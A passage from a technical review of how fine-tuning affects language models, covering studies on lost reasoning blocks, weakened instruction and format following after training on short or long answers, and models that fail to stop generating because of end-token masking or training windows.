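For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the surviving reasoning seems to have stayed sound. Twist and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini check 100 valid GSM8K reasoning blocks from before training and 100 from after it, step by step and without the stated final answer. It judged 94% of the blocks from before training correct, and 92% of those from after. The set of problems on which the model still reasoned correctly also stayed much the same. Of the 152 in that set at the end of one run, about 147 were already in it 400 training steps earlier.

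Code was the least affected of the three domains. The only large drop was for Llama-R1-8B in the no-block format, where valid reasoning fell from 91.4% to 68.6%.

### How far the result generalises

The result does not depend on a single run. Twist and colleagues compared the two seeds for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B across all tasks and training methods except distillation, and the final valid rates never differed by more than 6.6 points. On a fresh sample of 256 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-8B's valid rate fell by 34.0 points, close to the 38.3 points on the original sample. Halving the learning rate generally preserved the blocks for longer, but the models learned less chemistry. Doubling it made the blocks disappear faster. Qwen3-8B's chemistry reasoning collapsed quickly at all three rates.

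Further runs, with one seed each, changed the model size or the training data. Like the 8-billion-parameter version, Qwen3-14B rapidly lost valid reasoning on chemistry in both formats while its accuracy there improved. Twist and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,674 maths problems from OrcaMath or 2,674 programming examples from SelfOSS instead of chemistry.

Training on maths data with empty reasoning blocks quickly eliminated valid reasoning on GSM8K. Valid reasoning also collapsed on chemistry, now the unfamiliar subject, but much more of it survived on code. Training on programming data did the most damage on code and had less consistent effects on chemistry and GSM8K. The loss therefore tends to be worst in the domain of the training data, so a test on an unrelated benchmark could easily miss it.

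Leaving out the block had protected Qwen3-8B's GSM8K reasoning when the training data were about chemistry. With the maths and programming data in these runs, it sometimes delayed the loss of reasoning or confined it to one domain, but did not reliably prevent it.

All the models here have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. The main comparison uses a single dataset. Each test has 256 questions, so many of the percentages have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. All the runs used LoRA, which can preserve existing abilities better than full fine-tuning, so updating every weight might do more harm.

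Greedy decoding is a more awkward limitation because it hides how likely the model was to reason. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of an opening tag from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises that of some other token to 0.51, greedy decoding goes from always writing the tag to never writing it. With random sampling, the same model would still open a block about half the time. A valid rate of 0% therefore means that opening a reasoning block was never the most likely option, but its probability could be small or fairly large. People also often run these models with sampling. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) sampled Qwen3's reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, as the models' documentation recommends.

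### Evidence from other groups

Several other groups have seen similar damage, though they measured it less directly. In the closest match, *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to judge whether an AI tutor's reply identified the student's mistake. The model could answer only "Yes", "No" or "To some extent". They trained it with LoRA on about 2,000 examples at a learning rate 20 times that of Twist and colleagues, and scored it by macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight and reaches 1 when every label is right.

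| Qwen3-14B on identifying mistakes | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Bhalerao and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched on, the model produced an empty reasoning block and then a free-form solution to the student's maths problem instead of a label. Adding 1,000 synthetic examples of the rarer labels to the training data brought the score with reasoning on back to 0.72. That score alone does not show that the model was reasoning again, because it could give a correct label without reasoning.

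In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. Fine-tuning on only the single token that gives the decision raised macro-F1 from 0.096 to 0.620 with reasoning off, but lowered it from 0.536 to 0.367 with reasoning on. Prompting the model to reason, or starting the reasoning for it, made the decisions even worse. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training suppressed reasoning, but they don't report how often this model still produced a reasoning block.

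They also report that Qwen3-30B "degrades" when it reasons after the same training, but this is weak evidence of damage because the model improved on its starting scores both with and without reasoning. After training, it scored 0.713 with reasoning off and 0.562 with reasoning on, while the starting model had scored only 0.494 with reasoning on.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B on medical questions whose answers included no reasoning. Accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and the average output shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. This agrees with Twist and colleagues' finding that Olmo-3-7B gains little from this kind of training. But we can't tell from the average length whether the reasoning was shorter or the blocks were left unfinished.

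The largest drops in accuracy outside the training domain come from *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026). The team took two small Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason about maths through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them with ordinary LoRA on eight sets of commonsense questions, one at a time. Average maths accuracy fell from 63.8% to 8.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 80.1% to 9.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two models took different maths tests. Training on tool use did far less harm, leaving accuracy at 58.2% and 75.0% respectively, so the damage depends greatly on the type of target.

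Fang and colleagues measured accuracy but not the form of the output, so these figures are hard to interpret. After training on one commonsense dataset, ARC-Challenge, the larger model's score on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to zero, while its score on the science questions of MMLU fell from 65.9% to 42.0%. Even a model that guessed without any working would probably get a few word problems right, so the zero suggests that the drop was at least partly due to the grader no longer finding the answers. A multiple-choice test like MMLU is less affected by that problem.

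None of these four groups sorted the fine-tuned models' outputs into valid, empty, missing and truncated reasoning blocks. Their results make it more credible that training on answers without reasoning damages reasoning in general, but the rates at which blocks disappear still come from Twist and colleagues' experiments.

### What a valid block is worth

A valid reasoning block may have had no influence on the answer, and Mendi and Bent's experiments show how difficult that is to test. To see whether the starting model relied on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short, and many of the model's decisions changed. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. The content had a modest effect too, since keeping the real first half of the reasoning moved decisions back towards the original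 ones.

They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the decision from the model's internal activations. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the starting model reasoned, a probe scored 0.66, barely above the 0.63 of a classifier that used only the conversation text. After the reasoning, the probe score rose to 0.98. In the fine-tuned model, with reasoning off, it was already 0.997 at the end of the prompt. Training on bare decisions had taught the model to decide before writing anything. If someone later forced this model to fill in a reasoning block, the text might only justify a decision the model had already made.

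Losing the reasoning block matters to anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning or who also uses the model for problems it solves better with reasoning. It matters much less for a narrow task with short answers. Lenz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 and other models on 518,116 short question-and-answer pairs, most of them about diagnosis codes for tumours, and tested them on real diagnoses from a German hospital. Among well-formed answers, Qwen3-8B's rate of exactly correct codes rose from 6.7% to 42.5%. In the original Qwen3 models, turning on reasoning did not improve that rate and made them more than 100 times slower.

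## How fine-tuning weakens obedience to instructions and answer formats

People and software depend on the form of an answer even when the task needs no reasoning block. A user may want three bullet points, a reply in Italian or a particular closing line, and a grader may look for the result after a fixed phrase. Fine-tuning on very short answers makes models worse at following such requirements, and so does fine-tuning on very long reasoning, although the first shortens the output and the second lengthens it.

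### Training on short factual answers

Shi and colleagues measured what chat models lose when they are taught new facts. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on two subjects separately, producing six models. Each training set held 9,600 question-and-answer pairs. One set came from technical documents on energy and engineering, and the other came from biomedical articles that appeared between May and August 2026, after the release of all three models. Training updated every weight and used one pass through the data.

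The answers averaged about 30 tokens. The starting models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340, even though they were capped at 512. Shi and colleagues switched reasoning off in every test, so any difference between a starting model and its fine-tuned version comes from the weights, not from how long the model reasoned first.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Mean change (points) | Range over six models | Median words, before and after |
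|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190, 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reason, then answer in a set format | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122, 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Write working Python functions | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46, 23 |
| MATH-500 | Solve maths problems | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242, 42 |
| MMLU | Give the right option the highest probability | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | no written reply |

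The models did learn the new facts. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the test questions rose by 21 points, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%. Phi-4-mini's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 73.7% to 3.7% after the same training, while its MMLU score fell by only two points.

Lost formatting accounts for much of the fall in correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard. Although the prompts contained three worked examples, unreadable replies rose from 96 to 721 of the 1,620 in the six tests, while correct ones fell from 1,154 to 571. Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole loss, even though unreadable replies rose by more (625) than correct ones fell (583), because accuracy among the readable replies also dropped, from 76% to 64%. The model also cut its working from 122 words to 54, which is likely to cause more mistakes.

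### How much of the loss comes from short replies

Shi and colleagues compared 60 models that they had fine-tuned with ten different methods. The models that shortened their replies most also tended to lose the most accuracy on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). One might suspect a trivial reason, namely that short replies miss the minimum word counts that some IFEval prompts set. The results by type of instruction rule that out as the main cause:

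| Type of instruction | Instructions per model | Followed before (%) | Followed after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, such as no commas | 14 | 90.5 | 81.0 | −9.5 |
| Length | 32 | 59.4 | 48.4 | −11.0 |
| Letter case | 23 | 84.1 | 63.8 | −20.3 |
| Keywords | 44 | 81.8 | 50.8 | −31.0 |
| Format, such as sections, lists or JSON | 36 | 89.8 | 35.2 | −54.6 |
| Repeat the prompt, or give two answers | 16 | 72.9 | 10.4 | −62.5 |
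| Response language | 5 | 100.0 | 33.3 | −66.7 |
| Placeholders or a postscript | 12 | 100.0 | 23.6 | −76.4 |
| Set phrase at the start or end | 13 | 89.7 | 12.8 | −76.9 |

Brevity can still explain part of this table. A 20-word reply easily avoids commas, but it has no room for several titled sections or a full copy of the prompt. The model must have some other reason for failing to add a short closing phrase or write in French, since a short reply can do either. SmolLM3-3B's reply to the request for an all-lowercase letter shows both problems. It was only eight words long, compared with the starting model's 155, and it began with a capital letter, which its length doesn't explain.

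A change in reply length seems to be a good indicator of how far a model has moved from its earlier behaviour, but only partly the cause of its failures. Shi and colleagues took the IFEval prompts that a model had handled correctly before fine-tuning and compared the length of each new reply with the original. After ordinary fine-tuning, replies less than a quarter as long as the original failed 79% of the time, and replies more than a quarter longer failed 52% of the time. Replies within about 25% of the original length still failed 43% of the time, although there were only 28 of them. In a variant of the training that kept MATH-500 solutions at their original length, accuracy on that benchmark still fell by 4.3 points.

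The fine-tuning loss may explain why models start to stop early and ignore instructions together. In thousands of examples, the end token follows a sentence or so of text, so training makes an early stop more likely. The questions ask only for facts, and no target answer depends on a request for lowercase letters or a closing phrase, so the loss doesn't penalise a model that stops following such requests. When Shi and colleagues mixed in the starting models' own answers to general instructions, the average fall on IFEval shrank to 2.6 points, which fits this explanation.

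These results cover small models, two subjects and 300 training steps. The IFEval figures come from the same 120 prompts for all six models. The drops are far too large to be due to chance, but their exact sizes may differ for larger models or other data.

### Training on long reasoning

People often turn an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model by training it on long worked solutions to maths or programming problems. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared three such reasoning models with the models they came from. They used IFEval's strict, prompt-level score and FollowBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini.

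| Starting model | Reasoning model made from it | IFEval, before and after | FollowBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4, 78.7 | 61.8, 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0, 58.0 | 60.1, 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0, 57.1 | 59.1, 46.7 |

The reasoning models write far more than their starting models but follow fewer instructions. However, IFEval consists of everyday requests, such as writing letters and advertisements, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on maths. Fu and colleagues therefore built MathIF, a benchmark that adds one, two or three checkable constraints to each of 420 maths problems. Typical constraints are to use no commas or to end with the words "Any other questions?". The main score is the share of problems on which the model meets every constraint, whether or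 not its solution is right.

In May 2025, the best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems. Larger models did not always score higher, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 41.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%. The specialist Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, which do not mark off their reasoning from their answer, scored below 10%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a clear boundary between the two may help, but these models also differ from the others in size and training.

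To see what the training itself does, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on maths. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about 18,000 correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, each with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers, and in one variant they added a bonus of 0.1 for using the think tags. Qwen2.5-7B changed the most:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Every constraint met on MathIF (%) | Average maths accuracy (%) |
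|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with the bonus for tags | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the number of problems on which the model met every constraint from 67 to 33. Reinforcement learning did less harm on its own, and very little with the bonus for tags. The bonus's apparent benefit may be due to chance, because it didn't help the two maths-specialised models.

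The other three models are weak evidence either way. They started at about 10%, and no training method changed their scores by more than about two points, or nine problems out of 420. Scores fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but each drop alone is within the margin of error. Many of the trained models ended up between 7% and 9%, which may be roughly what a model scores when it meets constraints only by accident. If so, these models' scores had little room to fall.

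### Changed weights or longer reasoning

A comparison between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1-32B doesn't isolate the effect of the different weights, because s1-32B also reasons at length before it answers. That reasoning could lower the score even if the weights were unchanged.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested that possibility by giving each model the same prompts twice, first asking for a direct answer and then telling it to think step by step about the constraints before answering. On IFEval, with the more lenient scoring, 13 of 14 models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned first. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, which rose from 53.0% to 56.4%.

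Li and colleagues also read the replies to all 541 IFEval prompts, looking for cases where reasoning had changed the outcome. Reasoning often helped with exact wording and structure. For example, one prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a telephone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop after the number without reasoning, but left it out with reasoning. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

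Some of the measured harm, however, comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues meant to grade only the answer, but in one of their published examples, an Italian haiku with no commas failed a no-comma rule because the reasoning before it had commas. In another, the prompt bans commas but also asks the model to repeat the request, which has a comma in its last sentence. The reply written after reasoning repeated that sentence and failed, while the direct reply left it out and passed. It isn't clear how many of the 541 prompts have problems like these, so the average effect of reasoning may be smaller than measured.

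Fu and colleagues sorted the MathIF outputs of three models into six groups by reasoning length and found that compliance fell as the reasoning grew longer. On its own, this is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes the drop, because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more broken constraints. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73.3% of the grade-school problems and 18.3% of the competition problems from AIME.

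In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues appended the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its reasoning, which made it continue. The share of constraints it met on grade-school problems fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. Since neither the weights nor the problems changed, the extra reasoning must have caused the fall, at least in this one small model and with this rather artificial way of prolonging its reasoning.

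Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%. The model had therefore been able to follow many of the instructions it broke. However, its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminder helped Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B much less. The share of individual constraints it met rose from 32.3% to 33.1%, and its accuracy fell by 22 points.

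The next table shows what differed in four of these comparisons. The scoring rules vary, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Comparison | Weights | Reasoning before the answer | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: training on short answers, IFEval average | Changed | None in either | 73.3, 28.5 |
| Fu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1-32B, IFEval | Changed | Added | 81.0, 58.0 |
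| Li and colleagues: Llama-3-8B-Instruct told to reason, IFEval | Same | Added | 75.2, 59.0 |
| Fu and colleagues: Qwen3-32B with a reminder, MathIF | Same | Extended, with the constraint repeated | 43.8, 59.3 |

For short answers, the damage clearly comes from changes to the weights. For long reasoning, nobody has separated the effect of those changes from the effect of reasoning at run time in the same model. That would require testing s1-32B without its reasoning and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with an instruction to reason. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 16 points from reasoning alone, so reasoning could account for a good part of the 23-point gap between s1-32B and its starting model.

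Fu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further reinforcement learning on maths, with different limits on output length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of MathIF problems on which the model met every constraint rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but its average maths accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and maths accuracy rose to 39.8%. Further training on maths therefore seems to lower compliance only when it lets the reasoning grow longer.

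A capable reasoning model can also keep nearly all of its instruction following. In tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% on IFEval and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%. They warn that the two models differ in more than their reasoning. One difference that probably matters here is that DeepSeek gave R1 further general training after it had learned to reason, whereas s1-32B had only supervised fine-tuning.

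### Attention to the instruction

Both teams suspect that long reasoning draws the model away from the instruction, which may lie thousands of tokens back by the time the model writes its answer. Li and colleagues tried to measure this through attention. To produce each new token, every layer combines information from the tokens before it and gives each of them an attention weight. These weights add up to one.

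For each prompt, GPT-4o picked out the words that state the constraints. Let $C$ be the set of those tokens, and let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the attention that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ when the model generates token $t$, averaged over the parallel units (heads) in that layer. The constraint attention is the average over the constraint tokens:

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

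Li and colleagues averaged this over the tokens of the answer, once for the direct reply and once for the reply after reasoning, and subtracted the second from the first:

$$\Delta\beta^{(l)} = \bar{\beta}^{(l)}_{\text{direct}} - \bar{\beta}^{(l)}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

A positive value means the model attended less to the constraints after reasoning. Values were positive in most cases for the two models tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On average, the drop was larger where reasoning had made the model break a constraint than where it had helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

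A drop in attention to the constraint is weak evidence by itself, because the measure falls almost automatically as the response gets longer. Suppose the prompt has 60 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Each constraint token gets 1/60 of the attention at the start of a direct answer, but only 1/600 after 540 tokens of reasoning. The measure has fallen by 90%, even though the model still treats the constraint like every other token. The measure also excludes attention to any copy of the constraint inside the reasoning, and a model that has just written "no commas" in its plan can follow the rule by attending to the plan.

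The difference between helpful and harmful cases is more informative, since reasoning came before the answer in both, but it is still a correlation in two very small models. To show that low attention causes the failures, an experiment would have to raise attention to the constraint and change nothing else. The reminder experiment by Fu and colleagues comes closest, but it repeats the instruction nearer to the answer, and the repetition might help regardless of distance.

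The evidence on reasoning length also conflicts. The "Wait" experiment suggests that longer reasoning does more harm, which would be expected if distance from the instruction were the main problem. But Li and colleagues found almost no relation, for most models, between the length of the reasoning and the change in score on each prompt. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was −0.07 on IFEval and 0.02 on ComplexBench, a benchmark of more complicated instructions. Planning a letter probably takes much less text than solving a maths problem, so distance may matter only when the reasoning is very long. Neither team tested that directly.

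### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users sometimes want to control a model's reasoning as well as its answer, for instance to read it in their own language or pass it to a program as JSON. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well six open reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning. They paired each of 300 maths and science questions with one of six instructions: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals or avoid commas. The instruction applied to the reasoning block in one version of the test, and to reasoning the model had to write out in its answer in the other.

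On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time in the answer and 15.6% of the time in the reasoning block. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had the highest rates, 78.7% in the answer and 25.0% in the reasoning block. No model ever reasoned in JSON or in capitals, though GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its answers. Reasoning in a requested language was much easier. DeepSeek-R1 always did so, and every other model did so more than a quarter of the time.

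Kwon and colleagues also found that compliance in the reasoning was lower on harder question sets. This held after they adjusted for reasoning length, so length can't fully explain it. But each model's correlation rests on just five question sets.

This gap may not be damage, because the models may never have learned to follow instructions in their reasoning. Kwon and colleagues had no starting models to compare with, so they couldn't check. They point out that reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct results and puts little weight on the form of the reasoning. That would explain why the same model can write JSON in its answer but never in its reasoning block.

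Adding training examples that follow instructions improves compliance, as expected if such examples were missing before. Kwon and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems, edited its reasoning to obey an instruction, and fine-tuned the model on 238 of the edited solutions. Compliance in the reasoning rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. When they extended the training to about 950 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

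The model might have learned only those six instructions. In an April 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian tested whether the gain carries over to other instructions. Four models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) were each fine-tuned with LoRA on 240 similar edited examples. On CoTControl, a separate set of instructions about reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or repeating a given sentence, average compliance over 900 questions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Excluding the instruction to use capitals, the only one that closely matched the training data, reduced the gain only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

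Those 240 examples contained roughly 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, about as much text as the 9,600 short answers in each of Shi and colleagues' runs. Similar amounts of fine-tuning text can therefore weaken one kind of obedience or strengthen another, depending on whether the examples contain instructions and responses that follow them. The two results don't contradict each other, because Nishimura-Gasparian raised a score that began close to zero and did not test whether the models still followed instructions about their answers.

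More than nine in ten attempts still failed after the fine-tuning. The GPT-OSS models improved more than the Qwen models, and the effect on accuracy was mixed. When instructed to put "meow" between the words of its reasoning, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B did so but produced no coherent reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian says developers are unlikely to deliberately train models to follow such instructions, and takes the quick improvement as a sign that the ability was already latent in the models.

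Some newer models have become better at following instructions about their reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian gives compliance rates of 2.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and notes that OpenAI seemed unsure of the reason. Because compliance changed so much between releases, scores from 2025 are a poor guide to current models.

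## Why modified models fail to stop

Fine-tuning on short answers makes a model stop too soon. Other changes to the weights make it keep writing after it has answered, or reason until the software cuts it off. A small drop in the probability of stopping can be enough to cause this, because the model can either stop or continue after every token.

### Stopping as a repeated draw

Suppose the end token has the same probability $p$ at every step and the program samples each token at random. The chance that the model is still running after $n$ tokens is

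$$P(\text{still running}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.01$ of stopping at each token, the chance that it is still writing after 1,000 tokens is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If fine-tuning lowers $p$ to 0.0001, that chance rises to $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, and the average length, $1/p$, grows from 100 tokens to 10,000. At any single step the two models behave almost identically, since both nearly always write another token.

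In a real model, $p$ is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jumps when the answer is complete. With $p_t$ for the probability at step $t$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{still running}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-p_t)$$

and only the places where a reply could reasonably end contribute much. Say that the end of each paragraph is such a place. A model that stops there half the time has a 0.1% chance of getting past ten paragraphs, while one that stops there 2% of the time has an 82% chance. A model that misses its best opportunity, right after the answer, also has to write something else, such as a new question, and the end token may be unlikely after that.

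Whether a model stops also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it never picks an end token with probability 0.4 when a line break has probability 0.5. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If the end token falls outside the set, it cannot be sampled at that step.

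### The 2020 theory of endless output

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, worked out when a language model can run forever. Their definition of a recurrent model includes transformers, the design behind today's models. A model computes its token scores from an internal vector, and common components such as layer normalisation keep that vector from growing without limit. The end token's probability then never falls below some constant $\xi > 0$, so the chance of running forever is at most

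$$\lim_{t\to\infty}(1-\xi)^t = 0$$

Sampling from all the tokens therefore always ends eventually. But Welleck and colleagues also built a small network that meets this condition and always ranks the end token last. Greedy decoding, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling all drop tokens. Any decoding rule that drops even the least likely token can never pick this network's end token, so the output never ends.

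After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text in which every passage finished with an end token, a small GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) failed to stop within 500 tokens in 37.91% of its continuations under greedy decoding. A variant whose end-token probability had to rise at every step always stopped within that limit, but it predicted the text less well.

The theorem still applies because people still use these decoding rules, but it shows only that endless output is possible, not whether a particular model produces it or how often. The theory's guarantee that output will end also has little practical value, because $\xi$ could be one in a trillion, while most services stop generating after some tens of thousands of tokens. The 37.91% figure is a poor guide to current models, which can be far more reliable. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that only 31 of 45,000 responses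 from three models reached a limit of 65,536 tokens. In 25 of them, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition.

### Closing the block and ending the reply

A reasoning model has to stop twice, first ending its reasoning with a closing think tag and then ending its reply with an end token. A weight change can make one of these less likely without affecting the other.

The model can also produce the end token too early, inside the block, as the fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B did on GSM8K. Twist and colleagues point out that a higher token limit might let some overlong reasoning finish, but it can't help when the model has already ended its output.

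Some small Qwen reasoning models fail to close the block even as released, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), so the failure does not always come from a later change to the weights. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to count both stops separately in the starting model as well.

### End tokens that the loss ignores

The clearest example of a model losing its ability to stop comes from Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. They continued pretraining a partly trained model at Baidu on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 47.27% to 25.14%, which looked like a loss of reasoning ability.

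In one reply, the model correctly answered "Yes" to a question about what had caused a man's death, then continued straight into a web page about calculating expected returns. About 60% of the replies with surplus text continued with the marker that opens a web document in the training data.

End tokens made up 0.1% of the training data and were correctly placed between documents. But the training code masked them from the loss, so they served only as context and the model never learned to produce them. Li, Yuan and Xu then changed only that mask and trained again with the same data and settings. The table compares the three models, in percentages, on the 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, except in the last row, which covers the whole benchmark.

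| | Before continued pretraining | After, end token masked | After, end token counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted reply begins with the correct answer | 50.4 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Grader accepts such a reply | 99.8 | 37.3 | 99.7 |
| Accuracy on these questions | 50.3 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Accuracy on all of BIG-Bench Hard | 47.3 | 25.1 | 66.4 |

The third row is the product of the first two. On these questions, the model with the masked end token began with the right answer far more often than before, and its score was lower only because of what it wrote afterwards. Unmasking the end token left the first row unchanged and restored the second.

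The gradient of the loss suggests why masking a token makes it less likely instead of leaving its probability unchanged. At each position that counts toward the loss, training lowers the score of every token except the target. A masked end token is never the target, so training can only lower its score. The token after it still counts toward the loss, which teaches the model that a new document starts at a boundary. That would explain why the model opened a web page where it should have stopped.

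Most of the other benchmarks did not reveal the fault, probably because many of them compare the probabilities of fixed options or extract a number from the reply. The score on HumanEval, which tests generated code, rose slightly, from 28.05% to 32.32%, but it reached 42.07% when training counted the end token. A higher score therefore does not rule out a stopping fault. The experiment identifies the cause convincingly because only one thing changed. It does not show how much effort it would take to repair the damaged model, since the repaired version came from repeating the training.

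A more ordinary mistake has the same effect. Training code usually fills shorter examples up to a common length with a padding token and masks that token from the loss. If a model has no padding token, people often reuse the end token, and a script that masks every copy of it also masks the real one at the end of each answer. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) warns, without testing it, that such a model would never learn when to stop, and uses a separate reserved token for padding. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to stop, so a short fine-tuning run with this mistake may weaken that behavior without removing it.

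A faulty chat template can also leave the closing marker out of the training targets, and a length limit can cut off the end of each long example. In both cases, the token that should teach the model to stop is missing, even though the loss code may be correct.

### Reasoning longer than any example

A model can learn the end token well without ever training on examples that stop late. Part of what it learns seems to be how long its output should be. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on an artificial language of nested brackets, in which a model trained without end tokens could handle sequences up to ten times longer than its training examples. One interpretation is that predicting the end token makes a model roughly track how much it has written. The paper also cites vision-language models that were trained on long image captions and kept writing after they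 had described everything in the picture.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *One Byte, One Token* when they converted Qwen3.8-27B to process single bytes. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the rest of the network, and continued training on 4.77 billion bytes that counted towards the loss. A byte-level sequence is about four times as long as the same text in ordinary tokens, so most of the new training used windows of only about 4,000 tokens' worth of text.

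Under greedy decoding, an early pilot version reached the limit of 16,384 bytes without giving an answer on 34 of 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The original model gave a readable answer to every question. About half of the outputs that reached the limit got stuck repeating a short string of bytes, while the rest had little repetition but kept reconsidering the problem.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the byte loops to greedy decoding and the endless reconsidering to the training windows. End symbols counted towards the loss, but no window finished with one that counted, so the model was never trained on an unusually long stretch of reasoning that came to an end. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second model on windows that included such endings. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling reduced the number of answers without a readable result from 34 to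 24, so greedy decoding was not the only cause of these failures.

With reasoning on, the finished byte model reached the length limit no more often than the original on any of the seven main benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, for example, it did so on 93 of 1,008 questions, compared with 138 for the original. The comparison slightly favours the byte model, because its limit was four times the original's while its typical output was about three times as long. It hit the limit more often than the original on a few kinds of task. When asked to delete a word from a sentence, it did so on 43 of 100 questions (36 for the original), and on a spelling task it did so on 53 (33 for the original).

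### Why repetition sustains itself

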